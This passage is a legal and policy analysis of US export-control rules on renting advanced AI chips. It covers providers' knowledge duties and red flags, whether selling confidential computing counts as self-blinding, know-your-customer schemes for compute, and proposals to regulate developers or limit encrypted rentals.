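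Export Law Blog, discussing charges against a company called Amplifier Research, notes that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations explains when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. Under the bureau's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the regulations, an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. This matters for sealed machines because an engineer who spends a week helping a customer fix its training code may still learn what the model is for. Microsoft's local staff reportedly knew more about Unit 8200's project than headquarters did, which would be a poor defence under this guidance.

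Morrison Foerster explain that whether a party breaks the November 2026 rule depends on what it knew "at the time of the transaction". A dealer that ships chips in March without knowing of any Chinese customer does not break the rule by learning of one in June. The data centre has less protection, because a change in how it uses the chips can be a new transaction, which is judged by what the data centre knows at that time.

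### Red flags and the duty to ask

Under the standing guidance, a provider may normally rely on what a customer tells it without investigating further, unless a rule expressly requires more or there are red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest an unlawful use or user. Once a red flag appears, the provider has to ask about the use, the user and the destination, and judge whether the answers remove the concern. If they don't, it should hold off on the transaction or take the matter to BIS.

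The guidance also tells companies not to cut off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. A company may not, for example, have its sales staff discourage customers from mentioning what a product is for. BIS applied this principle to AI chips in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which states that exporters and others who transfer chips "may not self-blind to avoid license requirements".

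On the same day, the bureau published 11 new red flags and seven recommended checks. Law firms' summaries of the list include these warning signs:

- the customer won't disclose where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the seller can't find out;
- a customer that rents out computing cannot confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China;
- a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips;
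- the customer's line of business does not normally need many advanced chips;
- the customer's address matches or resembles that of a company on a US restricted list.

One of the checks is whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), BIS wants extra scrutiny above that size because such a site could supply a lot of computing for training. The example customer's 1,024 H100s draw at most 0.7 megawatts, so it would take about 14 such clusters to reach 10 megawatts, counting only the GPUs.

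None of the red flags that Hughes Hubbard and WilmerHale describe concerns encryption, and the policy statement doesn't mention it either. But the second red flag affects sealed rentals indirectly. A reseller whose customers all use confidential mode can still find out where they are headquartered, so it can't cite encryption as the reason if it fails to answer.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that these documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community", even though they are not regulations. That seems right about the general risk, since no chip seller can now say it had never heard of Chinese companies training models abroad. The argument is less convincing about a particular customer, because knowledge of that customer's plans still requires some specific sign. WilmerHale also reports that a senior BIS official promised larger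 penalties where red flags were present or an exporter had failed to check properly.

### Is selling confidential computing self-blinding?

A provider would argue that selling confidential computing is ordinary commerce. Hospitals and banks buy it to protect their patients and clients, and most of them have nothing to do with export controls. Sealing the hardware also deprives the provider of very little information it was using, because its privacy terms usually already kept it from opening customers' files, and it never saw the content of a training run in the normal course of business.

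The export regulations support this view. Since 2016, sending or storing unclassified controlled technology has not counted as an export if the data has end-to-end encryption of a set standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The provision covers data in transit and in storage, so it doesn't settle the status of a training run. But it would be hard for the government to justify treating a withheld key as suspicious in itself when it rewards customers for keeping keys from their cloud provider.

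A prosecutor would focus on the order of events. Suppose a provider asks a Singapore customer who its ultimate parent is, gets an evasive answer, and rents it 128 sealed servers anyway. The evasive answer is on the bureau's list of red flags, so the sale would be risky even without encryption. By sealing the servers, the provider also gives up one of its few ways to resolve its doubts. If a salesperson recommended confidential mode so that nobody would have to ask again, the sale would look very much like self-blinding.

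The US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, helps to separate these situations because it sets two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Selling a sealed machine might be a deliberate step, but it isn't wilful blindness without that belief. The export definition is somewhat harsher because it counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, even if the provider did nothing to avoid confirming the fact.

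The ordinary-commerce argument should therefore succeed when the customer raised no red flags, and fail when the provider left red flags unresolved. An investigator could look for evidence of unresolved red flags in the provider's emails and sales records, which encrypting the customer's data does not hide.

Small rentals by customers with military connections are harder to judge. A Chinese university with a defence laboratory might want one sealed server to fine-tune an image model. The computing power is far below the 12 million TPP threshold in the November rule, but the 2025 policy on military intelligence has no threshold. When the provider asks about the purpose, the university says the images are medical scans. That answer may be enough if the customer is the university's medical school and has a record of such research, but if it is an engineering department with no hospital partners,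 the provider still has a red flag and no way to check. Refusing confidential mode would achieve little if the provider's privacy terms still prevented it from opening the files. The provider would need the customer's permission to check them, or would have to decline the business.

### What a data centre can rely on for the recommender exception

Not knowing what a customer trains has opposite effects under the two current rules. Under the 2025 policy, a provider that honestly doesn't know of a military purpose needs no licence. Under the November rule, a provider with a Shanghai customer on 1,024 H100s already knows the two facts that trigger the licence requirement, where the customer is headquartered and how much computing it uses. The provider is exempt only if the system is a commercial recommender, so it needs some positive reason to believe that. Selling this customer confidential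 computing makes such a reason harder to find.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't specify what evidence a data centre should keep. The candidates are these:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | What the customer claimed, and when | Whether the claim is true |
| Contract terms | The provider's right to ask questions, limit use and suspend service | Breaches that nobody notices |
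| Ownership check | Who the customer is, and perhaps whom the system serves | What the chips compute |
| Outside audit | What data and code the auditor saw | What ran before and after the audit |
| Attested check during the run | Whether the sealed data and model passed agreed tests | Whether the tests define a recommender properly, or someone forged the result |
| Power and traffic readings | Signs that the run doesn't fit the claim | Language models and recommenders with the same design |

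A certificate has some legal weight, because the standing guidance lets a company rely on a customer's statement if there are no red flags. But the November rule's "robust due diligence" includes ownership, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to the workload. A cautious provider would assume that a one-line certificate isn't enough for a multimillion-dollar rental, and would at least have the customer name the shopping app, say who uses its recommendations, and promise to notify the provider before training anything else.

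If the customer is a large online retailer with no red flags, the provider could probably defend relying on a detailed certificate, a contract and an ownership check. That defence is weaker if the retailer is known for its language models, because the provider then has an ordinary reason to suspect a mixed workload. In that case it should ask for an audit or an attested check. It could also apply for a licence, which leaves the decision to BIS, or limit the rental to 758 H100s, provided it has no other customers who count towards the threshold.

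A data centre that later finds a certificate was false can't be sure of lenient treatment. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance on a different problem, advanced chips that data centres had obtained without the required licence. It let "bona fide operators" keep using such chips temporarily. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the bureau did not define the term, so it is unclear exactly whom the relief protects. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that the same guidance pointed companies to voluntary self-disclosure, the procedure for reporting one's own violations. If the bureau published a list of sufficient evidence for the recommender exception, honest providers would know what to collect, but dishonest customers would also know what to fake.

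### Asking who and how much

The simplest reform is to rely even more on customers' identities and the quantity of computing they use, which encryption doesn't hide. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out the fullest early plan. It proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer whose total computing passed a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The paper cites an estimate that this training cost $50 million. The example run costs about $4.4 million, so it would probably have fallen well below the threshold.

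A provider would collect the customer's incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. It would also ask for a general description of what the computing was for and details of anyone the customer sublet it to. During the rental, it would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it was running a finished model.

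The provider would report customers that matched a government profile of high risk. Egan and Heim suggest possible signs, including unclear funding, board members with strong links to a country of concern, and requests for far more computing than today's largest models need. Another is large amounts of data moving to or from such a country. A provider can measure this traffic even if the data is encrypted, but measuring it would not have caught the engineers who flew to Malaysia with their data on hard drives.

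Egan and Heim acknowledge that the stated purpose is the weak part of the scheme. Providers can collect statements but may find them hard to verify, and some were already designing confidential computing to make it technically impossible for them to see what customers are running. Egan and Heim propose starting by comparing the statement with the type of cluster, its network and the chip-hours. This can help separate training from inference, but it can't establish whom a model will serve.

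They also oppose a complete ban on Chinese access to US chips through the cloud, which a member of Congress proposed in July 2023. A buyer who obtains chips one at a time can combine them into a cluster that nobody in the United States sees, and the seller can't take them back. A cloud provider, by contrast, knows how much each customer uses and can cut off any customer at any time. They think a ban would make US companies lose business and push China to build up its own supply. They prefer to restrict large rentals by companies on the Entity List and to learn more about other Chinese customers first. The November 2026 rule is broader because it covers any company with a Chinese parent, but it allows for licences.

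Banking suggests how such a scheme might work in practice. US regulators hardly enforced banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports, but it also led more customers to evade reporting by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 limit. By 2022, checks against financial crime cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for computing, because few companies rent out or use that much of it. Their threshold would not cover small specialised models, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

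Customers can also split a training run between providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Seferis and Fist later proposed that a government body receive the records directly, which might avoid that problem.

Microsoft called for know-your-customer rules in 2023, and the other large providers should be able to afford the checks. The dispute is mostly about the rules' scope. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for combining linked sites. A rule based on the quantity of computing power also treats a weather institute like an AI company. But a provider can comply with it even if the customer has sealed the machine, whereas a rule based on content would require information the provider cannot see.

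### Putting the duty on developers

A developer that encrypts its work in a rented data centre can still answer a regulator's questions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already rely on this, and the main federal proposals of 2026 take the same approach.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make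 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

These measures put the duty on developers, and none gives a cloud provider anything to check or report. An evaluator inside the developer's company could read the training plan and question the staff, so it wouldn't matter that the cloud provider saw only encrypted traffic. The evaluator would learn far more about the training's purpose than the provider could, even if nothing were encrypted.

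But someone has to know that the developer exists. A company that never registers gets no evaluator, and one based abroad may ignore a US regulator. Liability works poorly against a company that has no assets in the country or has already dissolved. Congress could address this by requiring providers to confirm the identity and chip-hours of very large customers. The regulator would compare these records with the developers' own reports and would have reason to investigate any large run without a matching report. Providers would have to record little more than they already do, and questions about purpose would be left to the developer.

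### Attested disclosure for very large rentals

A government could also require customers above some size to answer agreed questions through attested software before a provider rents them sealed machines. Gloria Z and other supporters of this software value it because the customer reveals one answer instead of its files. The legal benefit to the provider may be just as important, because an attested answer is better evidence than a certificate, and a failed check would warn the provider in time to stop the rental.

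Some providers may not want that warning, since it could give them knowledge they would otherwise lack. A voluntary scheme would then attract mainly customers with nothing to hide and providers that were already careful. A legal requirement would fix this, but the government would have to write the tests, keep them up to date, and decide what happens when an honest customer fails one. The test results would also be only as reliable as the hardware, which researchers have shown they can fool.

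The case for a requirement is strongest where a rule depends on one fairly narrow fact, as the recommender exception does, because a program can't answer a question as broad as what a model is for. A regulator could start by letting companies that claim the exception choose between an attested check and an ordinary licence application. Those that distrust American chips or don't want to expose their code to the checking program could then apply for a licence.

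### Limits on confidential computing

The most drastic option would be to forbid confidential computing for rentals above a threshold. Investigators with a court order could then inspect a large training run in progress, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. They would lose this access if the customer bought its own machines or rented them in a country without the ban.

A ban on large rentals would also miss most small fine-tuning jobs, where content reveals the most about purpose, because these jobs usually use too few chips to reach any threshold.

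Many customers have good reasons to encrypt. EU data protection law lists encryption among the measures companies should consider for protecting personal data, and a hospital that trained a model on unencrypted patient records might have to explain why. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement with the provider may satisfy that test, but it won't prevent a dishonest administrator from reading the data.

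The weights of an advanced model are an especially valuable target, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. A ban on confidential computing for the largest runs would leave the most advanced weights readable on the provider's machines. A foreign spy could steal them there and give a rival government more than it would gain by renting chips.

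Egan and Heim expect that any requirement with a large effect on privacy would provoke a backlash from industry and weaken US companies. They cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how strongly technology companies resist such demands. The companies' warnings about such requirements are partly self-interested, but foreign customers could move to providers that still offered sealed machines.

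A narrower limit would keep most of the benefit of encryption. It could require a provider to record a large customer's ultimate parent company and stated purpose, and resolve any red flags, before switching on confidential mode. The provider would then have to ask while it could still refuse the rental, though it still couldn't verify everything the customer said.
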